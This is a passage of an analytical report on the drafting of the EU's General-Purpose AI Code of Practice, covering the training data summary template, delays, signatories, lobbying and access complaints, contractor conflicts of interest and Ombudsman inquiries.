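In January 2025 the AI Office showed participants how it had interpreted the answers. The slides, the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), compared providers' views with those of rightsholders and non-governmental organisations. Providers opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses or the precise composition of their data. Rightsholders and the organisations wanted a work-by-work account of every source. The AI Office proposed that providers should "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

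This meant listing the top 10% of the internet domains a provider had scraped. Small companies could list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was fewer. COMMUNIA had proposed a similar list of the top domains, weighted by importance. The sections on data sources largely followed the answer options in question 7.

The AI Office then took written comments. When the European Commission published the final template in July 2025, it said it had considered the views of 111 stakeholders. It kept the domain list but relaxed several other requirements. Under the January version, providers were to state the amount of data for each type of source. In the final version, they only had to choose one of three very broad ranges for each type of content, such as text or images, with all sources combined. They also no longer had to name large private third-party datasets that weren't licensed by rightsholders,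 unless those datasets were already publicly known.

Rightsholders did not get the work-by-work list they wanted. For domains outside the top 10%, the Commission recommended, but did not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they had scraped a particular site.

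## Did the process keep its promises?

The AI Office held the drafting rounds it had promised and took written comments in each. But the Code came out late, the Chairs dropped the performance indicators, and some insiders say other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops. The harshest criticism was that AI companies had much better access to the Chairs than anyone else.

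### Three drafts, ten weeks late

The Chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They received 354 written replies to the first and 336 to the second, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Each total is about one reply for every three people in the Plenary.

The call had promised two weeks for written comments. Participants had nearly four weeks for the second draft, over Christmas and New Year, and nineteen days for the third. But under the timetable in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), written comments closed on 15 January, while the working group on internal governance met on 16 January and the copyright group on 17 January. Participants in those groups had to send their comments before they could hear the Chairs discuss the draft.

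Fewer people seem to have commented on the third draft. Approximate numbers from Mateus Carvalho's AsktheEU request show a drop on two of the comment forms. Replies fell from 229 for the second draft to 158 for the third on the general form, and from 150 to 107 on the risk assessment group's form. Some participants may have become discouraged, but they also had less time to comment.

The schedule slipped well before the end. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, and it came three weeks late. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office didn't tell participants about the delay. The Chairs wrote in the draft that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation, but the European Commission, in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), still promised the final Code in May.

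By the end of April, the AI Office was telling stakeholders only that the text would appear "ahead of August 2025", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The US government's Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* also described intense lobbying by large technology companies. This pressure may have slowed the last stage, but the timetable was already tight.

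The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Providers had 23 days to study it before their duties applied, although enforcement was still a year away. The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties applied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

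The AI Office had also promised performance indicators "as appropriate". The Chairs included some preliminary examples in the second draft, then removed them all from the third and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The wording of the promise allowed this, but without indicators it's harder to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments.

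### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that Anthropic also signed. Google signed but warned that the Code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

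Meta made its position known long before there was a final text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reports instead that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Either statement put pressure on the Chairs, who were still writing the Code.

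### Did the companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025, based on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers. They argued that the large technology companies had enjoyed structural advantages from early on and had used them to weaken the Code. Some of their claims about the process have a named source and others don't:

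| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops | A "reported list" |
| Meetings had no chat function, and participants could react only with emojis | Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation |
| Participants could not unmute themselves; they submitted questions beforehand, and others up-voted them | None |
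| The AI Office sometimes side-stepped controversial questions | Unnamed sources |
| Participants had to request a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion | None |
| The AI Office did not distribute the minutes of the provider workshops | Unnamed sources |
| The AI Office did not provide a full list of individual participants on request | Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council |
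| Civil society got one workshop, near the end | Dinah van der Geest |

Much of this is how anyone might run an online meeting for 300 people, since it would be hard to hear if everyone could unmute themselves. According to the Commission's account of the November meetings, participants could give feedback aloud and question the Chairs. This is consistent with the investigation if the AI Office chose the speakers in advance.

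Up-voting does favour participants with allies, however, and allies were hard to find without a list of names. Pfister Fetz told the investigators that she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find like-minded people.

The claim about the minutes is more serious, because the AI Office had promised to share them. In December 2024, two months after the first provider workshop, the Commission wrote that minutes "will be shared". Carvalho's correspondence indicates that the Commission later held five sets of workshop minutes, though it's unclear which workshops they covered. Their existence doesn't prove that participants received them. The evidence that participants didn't comes from anonymous sources, and the Commission's published reply to the investigation didn't address this claim.

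In that reply, the spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept. When the European Commission announced the first provider workshop, it called these meetings "crucial" because providers could talk directly with the Chairs. Civil society groups had no equivalent until after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers then told them that only minor changes were possible.

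The Commission could have made a better case by defending the unequal access. Companies know which measures are feasible, and they have to carry them out. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since civil society got a place that the Act didn't guarantee and the providers got direct contact with the Chairs. Google still complained that developers were outnumbered.

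A voluntary code also needs signatures. One civil society representative, speaking anonymously, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign it. That is a good reason to listen to the companies, but not a reason to make other participants wait for the minutes. The need for signatures also gives the companies leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that once officials treated signatures as the measure of success, providers could dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

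### Did access change the text?

The investigators' best evidence of influence is in the lobby papers. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory list of systemic risks to the optional one. The Chairs moved it in the third draft. They also softened a copyright measure that the companies disliked, so that providers would only have to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about other people's datasets, rather than carry out due diligence on them.

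So the companies asked for changes and got them. That doesn't prove the workshops were responsible, because Google and Microsoft had sent these papers to member states, whose governments could also urge the Chairs to make the changes. The Chairs may also have found the arguments convincing.

The companies did not get everything they wanted either. An anonymous source at a non-profit told the investigators that the industry had resisted external evaluation, yet the third draft still required it before the release of models with systemic risk. Martin Ebers objected in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the AI Act did not require such evaluation and that the Code was meant only to clarify existing duties.

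In June 2025, Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati, of the non-profit The Future Society, alleged that a small group of leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They gave no source.

One of the copyright co-chairs, Alexander Peukert, did publish a list of his meetings. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes nine with companies that develop or host AI models: two with OpenAI and one each with Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba. It also includes five with rightsholders: Getty Images, the German news agency dpa (twice), and associations of music and scientific publishers. Two other entries name no organisation.

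The list confirms that companies met privately with Peukert, but so did some of their opponents. Several of these meetings took place after written comments closed on 30 March. Peukert discussed the third draft with OpenAI on 15 April, dpa on 17 April and the scientific publishers on 21 May. The only recorded discussions of the "final version" were with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in late June. The list doesn't disprove the claim about exclusive access, since Peukert was one of thirteen experts and the claim concerned the Commission.

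Private meetings after the deadline still favoured organisations with the staff and contacts to arrange them. A small authors' society that sent its comments on time and waited for the result would have missed another chance to influence the text.

### Protests from participants

Some participants complained to the Commission. The European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, wrote privately to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure" that it called "highly inappropriate". It repeated its concerns publicly in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). The council's officials were among the investigation's main named sources, so this statement doesn't independently confirm the findings.

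Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, had already left on 2 April. It said the Code lacked safeguards for the right to information and objected to the industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. The week before, the four groups that form the majority in the European Parliament had expressed concern that the rules were being watered down for technology companies, Eunews (2025) reported.

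Other organisations stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let the authorities "rubber stamp" the process, but leaving might lower the minimum standards.

### The dispute over the contractors

The contractors, Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, were supposed to provide logistical support. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's unnamed sources, they managed contacts with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. The sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments that would go into the drafting. If so, they did more than logistics, because a summary can determine which comments a busy Chair notices.

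Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had links to model providers. Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working on the Code. Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, advertised itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year plus VAT for access to its policy task forces and the opportunity to give input on its research priorities.

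According to earlier reporting, Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That could be literally true if French companies paid for the Copilot work. But Wavestone would still have had a commercial interest in Microsoft's AI products doing well.

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the job independently and impartially. The tender for this contract had a similar condition, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, and the Commission asked bidders to declare any conflicts. Their answers don't appear to be public.

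Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion here and that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but he thought they could be politically or democratically problematic. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had performed, and Intellera and CEPS didn't respond. The two campaign groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions either, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

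On 4 June 2025, the groups announced that they would complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. They had a precedent from 2020, apparently the one described in Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. That year, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company BlackRock for a study on banking regulation. The comparison is imperfect because BlackRock advised on policy directly, while Wavestone and Intellera supported the independent experts who wrote the text.

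The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In spring 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none concerned the contractors. The Commission holds documents that should show what the contractors did. Carvalho asked for about eight of them, including the contract and a final report, but the public correspondence doesn't show whether they were among the files he received.

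### Could the Commission correct the Code?

One of the three ongoing inquiries concerned the Code. Under the AI Act, providers must keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume, including during development. The Code seems to excuse them from this in some circumstances. MEP Sergey Lagodinsky argued that its exemption for missing energy data broke the law, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025).

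Lagodinsky first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. European Ombudswoman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to explain its position and to arrange a meeting by 20 March 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026). No result appears to be public.

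Critics on both sides seem to have assumed that the Commission could change the Code before approving it. Ebers thought the Code went too far and wanted the Commission to amend it first. Nemitz and Oueslati thought it was becoming too weak and wrote that the Commission could adopt it "potentially in a more rigorous version". If the Commission is right about its powers, it could not have made either change, and any mistake had to be caught while the Chairs were still drafting, which makes unequal access to them more important.

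The AI Office oversaw the whole drafting process and could have raised the energy problem with the Chairs. The Commission could also have imposed its own rules instead of the Code. But rejecting the whole text over one provision, three weeks before the duties applied, would have been very awkward.

### Later assessments

Researchers disagree about whether the process was too open or not open enough. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) compared it with traditional standard-setting, which usually allows limited public input and may involve fees that exclude smaller organisations. They thought a process in which independent experts mediate between many groups could be more accessible and legitimate, but warned that inclusion could become tokenism.

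Ebers considered the process overcrowded and rushed, with too few legal safeguards. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies develop harmonised standards, but the drafters of the Code had only Article 56 of the AI Act, which says little about procedure. This criticism seems fair, and it helps explain why participants argued about minutes and speaking slots. But Ebers went too far in claiming that the European Parliament had no input and member states no oversight. According to the European Commission, the Chairs presented their work twice to national representatives and once to a parliamentary working group in November and December 2024.

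Chatham House called the process transparent and inclusive, which is generous given the closed workshops. But it asked the AI Office to help produce a public report on the difficulties, including how to stop a consultation becoming overcrowded, which meetings to open and how to handle corporate lobbying. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS welcomed the final Code as a significant step but criticised the "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

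*Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 academic paper, concludes that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent". The paper cites Nemitz and Oueslati's article, so it adds little independent evidence about who influenced what.

### A smaller process for the labelling code

The Commission used a similar method for its next code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts again led working groups and took written submissions. This time, however, the Commission published the minutes of the first three meetings, held on 17 and 18 November 2025, and a participant list on its webpage *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). Providers, civil society and researchers took part in the meetings.

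The labelling code's drafting process was also much smaller. Six experts wrote the code with input from over 180 stakeholders, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The general-purpose Code involved thirteen experts and over 1,000 stakeholders. The labelling code's narrower subject may explain much of the difference. The Commission didn't connect the new openness to the earlier complaints in its announcement, but publishing the minutes and the list directly addressed two of them.
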